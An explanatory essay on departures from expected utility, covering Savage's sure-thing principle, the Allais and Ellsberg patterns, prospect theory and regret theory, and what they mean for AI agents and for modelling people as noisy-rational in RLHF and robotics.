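# Departures from expected utility and bounded rationality: the problem for AI agents built on Bayesian decision rules

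## The Bayesian decision rule and its two uses in an AI agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. An agent that follows it scores how good each possible outcome of an action is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. A Bayesian agent also updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. AI researchers use the expected utility rule in two ways. They build agents that follow it, or at least judge agents against it, and they also have those agents model humans as following it with some random error. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have documented choices that depart from the rule in systematic ways that random error does not explain.

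### Utilities, beliefs and a worked choice

In this literature, a lottery is any option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. Ranking the outcomes does not determine how far apart those numbers should be, so Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holiday destinations, but it also applies to the outcomes a delivery robot faces.

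Suppose the robot can reach a customer in 10, 20 or 40 minutes, and we assign a utility of 100 to 10 minutes and 0 to 40 minutes. If the customer is indifferent between a certain 20 minutes and a lottery with an 80% chance of 10 minutes and a 20% chance of 40, then 20 minutes has a utility of 80. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but once they are fixed, the customer's indifference determines the utility of 20 minutes.

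The robot has two routes. The short one crosses a bridge and takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open, or 40 if it is closed and the robot has to turn back. The long one takes 20 minutes either way. Nobody supplies the robot with the odds of a closure, so it has to hold a subjective probability, a degree of belief of its own. Degrees of belief count as probabilities only if they obey additivity: the probability of one or other of two exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. If the robot gives "closed" 0.1, it must give "open" 0.9. Expected utility, the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, then comes out as follows:

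- Bridge: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Long route: 80

As the robot heads for the bridge, a traffic feed reports a closure. The feed reports 80% of real closures, but it also reports a closure on 10% of the days when the bridge is open. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a closure is the probability of both a closure and a report, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, divided by the probability of a report. The law of total probability gives the divisor by averaging the probability of a report when the bridge is closed and when it is open, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The new probability is 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. The bridge is now worth about 53, so the robot takes the long route.

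A person on the same errand could differ from the robot in several ways. Their probabilities might not add up to one, they might revise them by something other than Bayes' rule, or they might have sound probabilities but not weigh the outcomes in proportion to them.

### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the numbers need not come first. One can begin from an agent's preferences between lotteries and ask when those preferences look like the work of an expected-utility maximiser. Their answer consists of four axioms:

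- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

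Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order. Independence makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities, so raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 1% is worth exactly as much as raising it from 50 to 51%.

In a lottery the probabilities are given, but the robot was not given a probability that the bridge was open. Leonard Savage dealt with this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, "10 minutes if open, 40 if closed" is an act. If the agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique additive probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent ranks acts by the expected utility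 calculated from these two functions. Savage infers the agent's beliefs from its choices between bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Why anyone should obey the axioms requires a separate argument.

### Three versions of the sure-thing principle

Savage motivated the most disputed part of the system with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and finds that he would. He asks the same about the Republican, and again he would. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. This is the sure-thing principle: whoever would choose an act if an event happened, and also if it did not, should choose it without knowing which. (The reasoning needs the purchase to have no effect on the election.)

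Savage never made that principle an axiom. As Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recount, he thought the phrase "if he knew" would drag in undefined terms about knowledge, and he kept the story as a loose motive for several formal axioms. The best known of them is P2, and almost all decision theorists since have used "sure-thing principle" as a name for P2. Under P2, if two acts give the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome must not affect which of them the agent prefers. An invented set of purchases shows the form, with payoffs in thousands of dollars:

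| Purchase | Democrat wins, railway built | Democrat wins, no railway | Republican wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A′ | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| B′ | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A and B have the same payoff in the last column, and so do A′ and B′. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer A′ to B′ as well. An expected-utility maximiser complies because the last column adds the same term to both sides of each comparison, and the terms cancel. But someone who prefers A to B can easily be drawn to B′ over A′, because B′ guarantees 40 and B does not.

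The independence axiom applies the idea behind P2 to lotteries. The part that the two options share is a third lottery, mixed into each with the same stated probability, and the axiom doesn't refer to events. An agent that doesn't know any of the odds can therefore violate P2 without facing a choice to which the independence axiom applies.

The businessman's principle and P2 also differ, since a person can satisfy the first while violating the second. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, gives an example, adapted here to drinks. A coin toss will decide what someone drinks, and she wants the drink to be the same however the coin lands. She therefore prefers either tea for certain or coffee for certain to any arrangement that gives tea on one side and coffee on the other. If tails brings tea, she prefers tea on heads, but if tails brings coffee, she prefers coffee on heads. This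 violates P2, because her preference about heads depends on what tails brings. But Liu counts a preference as "given heads" only when it holds whatever tails would bring. She has no such preference, so the businessman's principle has nothing to apply to and she satisfies it trivially.

Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a condition of case-by-case reasoning. This is consistent with Liu's result because their condition holds a single background outcome fixed while comparing the acts case by case, so it applies in situations where Liu's version does not. How much the businessman's reasoning requires depends on what "if he knew" means, and an experiment showing that people violate one version does not necessarily show that they violate the others.

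### Where the rule sits in an agent

In an agent built on the rule, the calculation is one part of a loop. The agent receives an observation and updates its beliefs about the state of the world. For each available action, it predicts the possible outcomes and their probabilities and values those outcomes with its utility function. It then carries out the action with the highest expected utility, which changes the world and brings the next observation. When the agent cannot see the state directly, its beliefs serve as its internal state. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, which covers planning under partial observation, treats this approach as optimal when the agent's model of its environment is known, and adds that it is often computationally intractable.

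Gathering information is also an action in this loop, so the agent chooses it by the same rule. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from current software agents, which are typically large language models (LLMs) connected to tools. A controller must estimate whether generated code will pass its tests. It starts with a probability that the code passes. It can consult a code writer, a retrieval system or a safety checker, each at a known cost, and it treats each reply as noisy evidence. After a reply z from source i, it multiplies its probability for each answer y by p(z | y) raised to a power αᵢ, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With αᵢ = 1 this is Bayes' rule; a smaller αᵢ gives less weight to a source that has a poor record or repeats what another source has already reported. The controller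 consults another source only when the expected improvement in its final decision exceeds the cost.

Papamarkou and colleagues propose this design but acknowledge that developers mostly orchestrate such agents by prompting, and that prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. They also don't think the language model inside the agent reliably updates as a Bayesian would. They argue that the controller around the model should update that way, because that is where costs have to be traded against risks.

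In the valuation step, an agent often does not simply choose the action with the highest expected utility. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) defines a wider class of agents that nearly maximise utility, including agents that trade expected utility against distance from a default behaviour. Many developers use an objective of this kind to train language models after pretraining. Such an agent still has beliefs and goals that affect its actions, but it does not strictly maximise the utility function it was given.

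### The same rule as a model of people

An agent that works with people needs to predict what they will do and to work out what they want. Most designers reuse the decision rule for this and add noise. The result is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a))

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility for that person and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one. Put a human courier in the robot's position after the closure report, with the bridge worth 53 and the long route 80. At β = 0.05 the courier takes the bridge about one time in five; at β = 0.1, about one time in sixteen. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is a large part of the model's appeal.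 (There are also derivations of the formula from limits on computation.)

The formula can also be used in reverse to infer what a person values from their choices, which is called reward inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs and the developers fit a reward function under which those comparisons are likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the noisy-rational assumption as the standard model in this setting, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback. Roboticists use the formula in both directions, to infer people's goals and to predict their movements. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to econometrics, where it described choices between a few discrete options, and doubt that it suits continuous movement as well. *Reward-rational (implicit)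 choice* (2020) extends the same form to many other kinds of feedback.

At any positive β, the model makes the option with the higher expected utility the more likely choice, which limits the behavior it can explain. Suppose most couriers take the bridge after a closure report. No positive β reproduces that with the utilities above, so a learner committed to the model has to change the utilities. It may infer that couriers hardly mind being 40 minutes late, when they could instead be misjudging the odds.

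Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list the two uses of the rule as separate assumptions: that approximate utility maximisation describes human behaviour well, and that AI systems should be designed and analysed as expected-utility maximisers. They reject both, but it is possible to reject only one. A robot can maximise expected utility while predicting pedestrians with a model that includes human quirks. A system that follows no utility function can still misread its users by assuming that they follow one.

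### Describing, prescribing and engineering choice

Expected utility theory can be a descriptive theory of how people choose, as it often was in classical economics, or a normative theory of how they ought to choose, which is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The encyclopedia's *Bounded Rationality* also distinguishes prescriptive theories, which recommend what a particular agent should do given its abilities. It draws a comparison with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums but do not describe how children add and would be a poor way to teach addition. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these three questions to settle another.

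The course slides *Making Simple Decisions* give engineers' usual reason for adopting the rule: if an agent's utility function correctly reflects the measure of its performance, maximising expected utility earns the highest performance averaged over the environments the agent could face. This is a good reason, but it also requires that the agent's probabilities match those environments and that the agent finish the calculation in time. An experiment in which people break the independence axiom counts against the rule as a description of how people choose. It has no direct bearing on whether a robot should use the rule, although it matters a great deal if the robot learns from those people.

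Herbert Simon objected that the classical rules of rational choice demand too much calculation. They require an agent to foresee every outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in the version discussed here, assign them probabilities. Simon knew of no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. His 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with something compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He acknowledged that he based his alternative on common experience rather than experiments.

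In that alternative, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much, without needing to estimate the probability of a better one. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal variations over sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. He later called this kind of search satisficing, and used the term bounded rationality for the wider idea of choice by an agent with limited time, information and computation.

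Some writers now use "bounded rationality" for almost any human departure from expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for instance, call people boundedly rational and list framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject is stricter and says that not every departure from the theory is a candidate for modelling bounded rationality, although it too includes prospect theory. The distinction between bounded rationality and other departures is therefore not sharp, but it is still worth keeping. A courier who picks a poor route for lack of time to compare them should do better with more time or a better map, whereas one who understands the odds and refuses to weigh outcomes in proportion to them may still refuse with more time to think.

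## Choices between known risks: the Allais pattern and prospect theory

Departures from expected utility are easiest to study when people know the odds. If an experimenter states every probability, people don't have to form or update beliefs, so any departure must lie in how they value the outcomes and combine them with the probabilities. The French economist Maurice Allais published two examples in 1953, partly to argue about what a reasonable person may choose. Since the late 1970s, most decision theorists have used them as evidence about what people do choose.

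The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky restated one of the examples in 1979 with smaller sums:

- Choice 1: $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- Choice 2: a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

Most of their subjects took the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, an expected-utility maximiser who chooses this way must satisfy both of these:

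- Choice 1: u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)
- Choice 2: 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), and so u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000)

No utility function can make the ratio of the two utilities both greater and less than 0.8. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't help, because a more curved utility function changes the ratio but still gives it a single value.

The pair breaks the independence axiom directly. Mix each option in choice 1 with a 75% chance of nothing, and the sure $3,000 becomes a 25% chance of $3,000, while the 80% chance of $4,000 becomes a 20% chance. Independence requires the ranking to survive the mixing. Researchers call the pattern the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio, here a quarter. (Someone who chooses this way may also want to change plans halfway through a gamble, which matters for whether an artificial agent should obey the axioms.)

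Allais's other example is a lottery version of the table of purchases used above to illustrate P2. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, although the two choices differ only in the last column, where both options in each choice have the same outcome. This is the common-consequence effect. "Allais paradox" usually refers to this effect, but some authors also use the name for the common-ratio effect.

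### How robust the pattern is

The common-ratio effect does not appear in every experiment, although for decades most of the field took both effects to be robust. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed the raw data from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices in 143 experimental designs. In 85 designs (59.4%) they found the standard pattern, in which significantly more people switched from the safe option to the risky one than the other way round. They found no effect in 43 designs (30.1%) and a reversed one in 15 (10.5%). Publication bias is less of a worry than usual because many of the articles were about other topics, such as smoking or household decisions.

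The common-consequence version held up less well in experiments. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), the same three economists, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 articles. They found the standard effect in 46.9% of the experiments, no effect in 33.3% and a reversed effect in 19.8%, and they call the effect a fragile finding.

How often people show the Allais pattern depends a lot on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In the common-ratio data, cutting the ratio from its median of 0.25 to the 0.01 that Allais used raises the chance of the standard pattern by about 13 percentage points. Stating plain probabilities, instead of describing the gamble in stages or as frequencies, raises it by about 21 points. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize, and when the payoffs are large and hypothetical.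 Large real payoffs seem to reduce it, but that estimate isn't statistically significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues allow for correlated errors within countries. For the common-consequence version, they highlight Huck and Müller's small-payoff laboratory experiment, in which only 4 of 79 subjects violated expected utility in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when it was real.

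Random error alone can produce part of the effect. Suppose someone fits the noisy-rational model, so their log-odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in expected utility. That difference is a quarter as large in choice 2 as in choice 1, so if they take the sure $3,000 80% of the time, they will take the 25% chance of $3,000 only about 59% of the time. If their errors in the two choices are independent, they will show the standard pattern in 33% of pairs and the reverse in 12%, even though their underlying preferences obey the independence axiom. Someone who leans towards the gamble in choice 1 will show the reverse pattern more often than the standard one, which may be why the effect tends to disappear or reverse when the middle prize is well below the top one.

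So it isn't enough to show that the standard pattern outnumbers its reverse. A majority that changes sides, as in Kahneman and Tversky's data, is better evidence. A single noisy chooser never crosses the halfway line because of a change of ratio. (A group can, but only if the minority in choice 1 has much stronger preferences than the majority.)

### Rank-dependent utility

Most theories that try to accommodate the Allais pattern keep a utility function and give up the idea that a probability counts in proportion to its size. A probability weighting function w turns each stated probability into a weight. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this form in 1992:

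w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, w(p) = p. Their median estimate for gains was γ = 0.61, which gives w(0.01) ≈ 0.06, w(0.1) ≈ 0.19, w(0.8) ≈ 0.61 and w(0.99) ≈ 0.91. The function therefore overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

Applying w to each outcome's probability separately leads to absurd choices. Suppose a lottery has ten equally likely prizes, from $100 to $109 in steps of $1. Each has a probability of 0.1 and so a weight of about 0.19, and the ten weights add up to almost 1.9. The lottery would then look better than a sure $110, even though every prize is less than $110.

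Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in the early 1980s, avoids this by weighting the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting that outcome or a better one, and apply w to it.
3. Subtract the figure for the next better outcome. The difference is the outcome's decision weight.
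4. Multiply each outcome's utility by its decision weight and add up the products.

The weights now always sum to 1, and improving a prize can never make a lottery worse. If w(p) = p, the result is expected utility.

Option B in Allais's table shows how ranking the outcomes affects their weights. The best prize, 500 million, has a probability of 0.1 and gets a weight of w(0.1) = 0.186. The chance of at least 100 million is 0.99, so the middle prize gets w(0.99) − w(0.1) = 0.912 − 0.186 = 0.726. That leaves 0.088 for winning nothing, so a 1% chance counts as if it were almost 9%. Option A has no such chance, which is a large part of its appeal. In option D, where people already face a 90% chance of nothing, one more percentage point hardly matters.

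### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman put forward in 1992, combines these weights with two ideas from their original prospect theory of 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of as levels of total wealth. They also typically mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. The value of an outcome x is

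- v(x) = x^α for gains
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

with α and β usually below 1, so that each further dollar matters less, and λ above 1 for loss aversion. Gains get their weights as in the steps above. Losses have a weighting function of their own, and one ranks them from the worst upwards: the worst loss gets the weight of its own probability, the next worst gets the weight of the two probabilities together minus the weight already used, and so on.

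There are no losses in Kahneman and Tversky's two choices, so only α and γ matter. With α = 0.88, the 1992 estimate, and γ = 0.61:

| Option | Weight of the prize | Value of the prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The sure $3,000 has the higher value in the first comparison and the 20% chance of $4,000 has the higher value in the second, as in the experiment. Lowering the probability of a prize from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, whereas lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight by only 10%, although both steps cut the probability by a fifth.

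The same parameters fail on Allais's table. To prefer A to B and D to C, an expected-utility maximiser would have to value 500 million at both less and more than 1.1 times as much as 100 million. Probability weighting with γ = 0.61 removes the contradiction, because any ratio between the two values from about 1.05 to 1.47 gives both choices. But an exponent of 0.88 makes 500 million worth 4.1 times as much as 100 million, so the theory predicts B over A. To predict A over B, the exponent would have to be below about 0.24. Cumulative prospect theory can fit either example, but we can't simply use the same parameters to predict choices over thousands of dollars and over hundreds of millions of francs.

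Researchers also dispute rank dependence itself. Bernheim and Sprenger set out to falsify it in an experiment, and recommended weights that ignore rank, combined with an aversion to complex lotteries. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in response that the experiment measured rules of thumb instead of preferences, and that earlier tests with better procedures had confirmed rank dependence. They acknowledged, though, that other researchers had already published many violations of it.

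A simpler explanation is that people dislike getting nothing. In both of Allais's examples, the only option that can never pay zero is also the only certain one, so the usual experiments can't separate a taste for certainty from an aversion to zero. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) ran laboratory experiments to separate them and found support for the aversion to zero but little or no evidence for the taste for certainty. If they are right, the pattern should weaken once every option pays at least something, even if only one is certain.

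### Preferences or mistakes

All these theories treat the choices as expressing what people want. People may instead want something closer to what expected utility recommends but find lotteries hard to evaluate. A good formula may be enough for an agent that only has to predict people, but which explanation is right matters a great deal if the agent acts on their behalf, since it would presumably aim to respect a preference and correct a mistake.

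The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) by removing the risk while keeping the arithmetic. He showed people sets of 100 boxes with money in them, for example 10 boxes with $25 and 90 with nothing. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, the subject received the average of all 100 boxes for certain, which is $2.50 in this example. Subjects then stated what each set was worth to them.

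Under cumulative prospect theory with the parameters above, a 10% chance of $25 is worth about $3.70, more than its expected value of $2.50, and a 90% chance is worth about $17, less than its expected value of $22.50. Oprea's subjects deviated from expected value in these directions when they valued lotteries. They deviated in nearly the same way when they valued mirrors, which pay the expected value for certain, so that valuing a $2.50 payment at more than $2.50 is a mistake. Across the lotteries with only gains or only losses, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors. People who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other (a correlation of 0.68), and only 14% of subjects showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. With students, more training and five times the stakes, the pattern was smaller overall and 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

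Critics replied that many subjects hadn't understood the task. In a Data Colada post about his reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, Uri Simonsohn reports that 75% of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% gave very different median valuations, which matched expected value for mirrors and prospect theory's predictions for lotteries. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%.

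Careless answers can also look like probability weighting. Someone who picks at random from a list of prices between $0 and $25 will on average overprice the 10% chance and underprice the 90% chance. Data Colada points out that binary choices don't have this problem, since random answers pull the result towards fifty-fifty, and that a binary-choice experiment by Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. This seems to me the strongest point against the original interpretation, though the selected 25% are probably also better at arithmetic than most people, and so less likely to make mistakes because of complexity.

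In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that the 2024 paper rejects prospect theory. The theory was always descriptive, and Oprea says the dispute is about what exactly it describes. Peter Wakker, a decision theorist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, goes further in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025). He accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same pattern and argues that this supports the theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived it from general principles of perception, which also apply where there is no risk, and in 1979 they already called some of its consequences normatively unacceptable. On this view, complexity is part of the explanation for probability weighting rather than an alternative to it.

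Oprea's experiment measured valuations and did not include the Allais pair. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the common-ratio effect. Their 999 main subjects chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, or between the same prizes with both probabilities cut to a fifth. They also faced riskless versions with the same arithmetic. When subjects made all their choices before answering any questions about them, the share taking the safer option was 17 percentage points lower with the reduced probabilities. The corresponding drop in the riskless versions was 14 points, which so far agrees with Oprea's findings.

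But the riskless effect shrank sharply when subjects had to fill in a table of each option's payoffs and probabilities before choosing, while the risky effect did not. Among risky choices, the effect was 15 points when subjects had filled in the table correctly and 8 points when they had made errors. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the riskless pattern came mostly from people who mistook the riskless tasks for lotteries, which leaves no reason to call the risky pattern a mistake.

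That is good evidence against one kind of confusion, but it does not show that the subjects' preferences violate independence. In the condition with tables, they took the safe option 74% of the time in the first type of task and about 59% in the second. A single noisy-rational chooser who took it 74% of the time in the first would take it about 55% of the time when the probabilities shrank to a fifth, so random error could account for a drop of this size. Bernheim and colleagues say they are studying the effect itself, not using it to test expected utility.

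They also asked subjects how confident they were. The common-ratio effect was reversed, by 15 points, among choices made with low confidence, while among the rest it was 19 points in the usual direction. If low confidence indicated a mistake, failing to show the effect would be the mistake. Bernheim and colleagues instead think that many people report low confidence because they can't know what a lottery will pay. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where subjects gave this as their main reason, they said that the uncertain payoff made it hard to know which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber consider it an open question whether the common-ratio effect is a mistake, and suggest that people may not fully know which choice is best for them.

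### Counting what might have been

Another reply keeps the independence axiom and changes the description of the outcomes. Someone who gambles and loses in choice 1 has given up a sure $3,000, whereas someone who gambles and loses in choice 2 would probably have won nothing anyway. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the two inequalities at the start of this section no longer contradict each other.

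In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) formalise this with a utility function that depends on the option chosen and on what every option would have yielded. They prove that an agent who maximises the expected value of such a function satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if its preferences are defined over these fuller descriptions. The same agent can appear to violate the axioms if one looks only at the money received.

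For the Allais pair they use a regret function that David Bell proposed in 1982. If a person receives y and would have received z from the other option, the utility is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

where λ sets the strength of the regret (and has nothing to do with loss aversion). When y is below z, the exponential term grows quickly, so regret outweighs the pleasure of having chosen well. If separate draws decide the two options, this function gives both of the usual choices at λ = 0.003, for example. In choice 1, the gamble carries a 20% chance of painful regret over the lost $3,000. In choice 2, the worst regret comes from holding the losing ticket for $3,000 when the other ticket would have paid $4,000.

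At λ = 0.003, however, missing out on $4,000 hurts as much as losing about $163,000, so this curve can hardly describe how people generally feel about such sums.

The regret account and prospect theory make different predictions if one draw decides both options in choice 2, so that every ticket that wins $4,000 would also have won $3,000. The chances of each prize are unchanged, so cumulative prospect theory predicts the same choice as before. With Bell's function and λ = 0.003, however, the person now prefers the 25% chance of $3,000. There is nothing to regret in the 75% of cases where neither option pays, and the other 25% of cases exactly reproduce choice 1. Independence therefore applies to the redescribed outcomes.

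That prediction is possible only because Bell's function specifies how regret works. Without a restriction like this, a theorist can treat any difference between two situations as a difference in outcomes, and then no pair of choices would count against independence. Koch and colleagues can recover a unique utility function only if the agent ranks situations that nobody can choose between, including policies that depend on knowing in advance how every option would turn out.

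A further difficulty outside the laboratory is that we normally see only the result of the option someone took. The expected value of a counterfactual utility generally depends on the joint distribution of the different options' results, which we can't learn from such data. Koch and colleagues identify the largest class of utility functions that avoid this problem, those that add up a separate term for each option's result. Bell's function isn't in this class, because regret depends on the gap between the two results.

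Redescription can also make preferences among ordinary options intransitive. If the regret attached to an option depends on the other options on the menu, a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when the options are offered two at a time. Koch and colleagues show that one can avoid such cycles by holding the comparison fixed across menus, but regret theory in its usual form does not do this.

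### Prospect theory inside a robot

Robots that work near people also have to predict risky choices. In 2020 most of them modeled people as either perfectly rational or noisy-rational. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced the expected reward in the noisy-rational formula with a value from cumulative prospect theory. The robot transformed the rewards with the value function v and turned the probabilities into rank-based weights.

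In the first study, an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. Kwon and colleagues varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people stopped in every condition, although stopping was the better choice on average only when the chance of a red light was 95%.

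They scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of choices is from the actual one, so lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The prospect-theory model's advantage came entirely from the 5% condition, where most people chose the option with the lower expected reward. The closest the noisy-rational model could come to this was predicting an even split.

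The second task was stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. Fifty people watched videos of both and answered online, and a large majority preferred the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model scored −1.3.

Then 10 people built towers with the actual robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. When it used the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner and its arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the work as more efficient with the prospect-theory model, but their preference for that robot was just short of statistical significance.

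The laboratory result shows that predicting the person's choice correctly is useful, but not that prospect theory explains the choice. The noisy-rational baseline was also risk-neutral: it treated points as utility, so the unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 and the stable one 20. Very slight risk aversion reverses that ranking. With a utility of x^0.97, which is almost a straight line, an expected-utility maximiser builds the stable tower. In the driving study, too, a driver who disliked large losses enough would stop at a 5% risk without misweighting any probability.

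In the cup task, probability weighting shifts the prediction in the wrong direction. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the 20% chance of success counts as 26%, and the unstable tower scores higher, 15.7 to 14.0. The fitted model must therefore have used other parameters, and it had several more to adjust than the model it was compared with. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same amount of data and acknowledged that theirs could overfit when data are scarce. They also noted that the robot has to know the person's possible rewards and their probabilities. Inferring unknown rewards from choices like these is harder.

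A version of the Allais test could separate the two explanations. The points for each tower would stay the same, but both chances of success would be cut to a quarter of their original values, so that the stable tower stands 25% of the time and the unstable one 5%. A person who maximises expected utility, however averse to risk, should build the same tower as before. A person whose choices follow cumulative prospect theory, with γ = 0.61 and an exponent between about 0.48 and 0.81, should switch from the stable tower to the unstable one.

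## Choices when probabilities are unknown: the Ellsberg pattern and sets of probabilities

In the experiments on the Allais pattern, people knew every probability. Elsewhere they seldom do, and a Bayesian agent fills the gap with a subjective probability of its own. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described some bets on which many people seem to have no such probability. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

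| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg thought that people would typically prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Experimenters have confirmed this, according to Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. There are only two payoffs, so an expected-utility maximiser simply takes the bet that is more likely to win. If P is the person's subjective probability, the two preferences require:

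- Red over black: P(red) > P(black)
- Black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red)

No additive probability satisfies both. Changing the utility function doesn't remove the contradiction. Neither does the probability weighting of the previous section, because any increasing function w preserves the order of the probabilities. The preferences also violate P2, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

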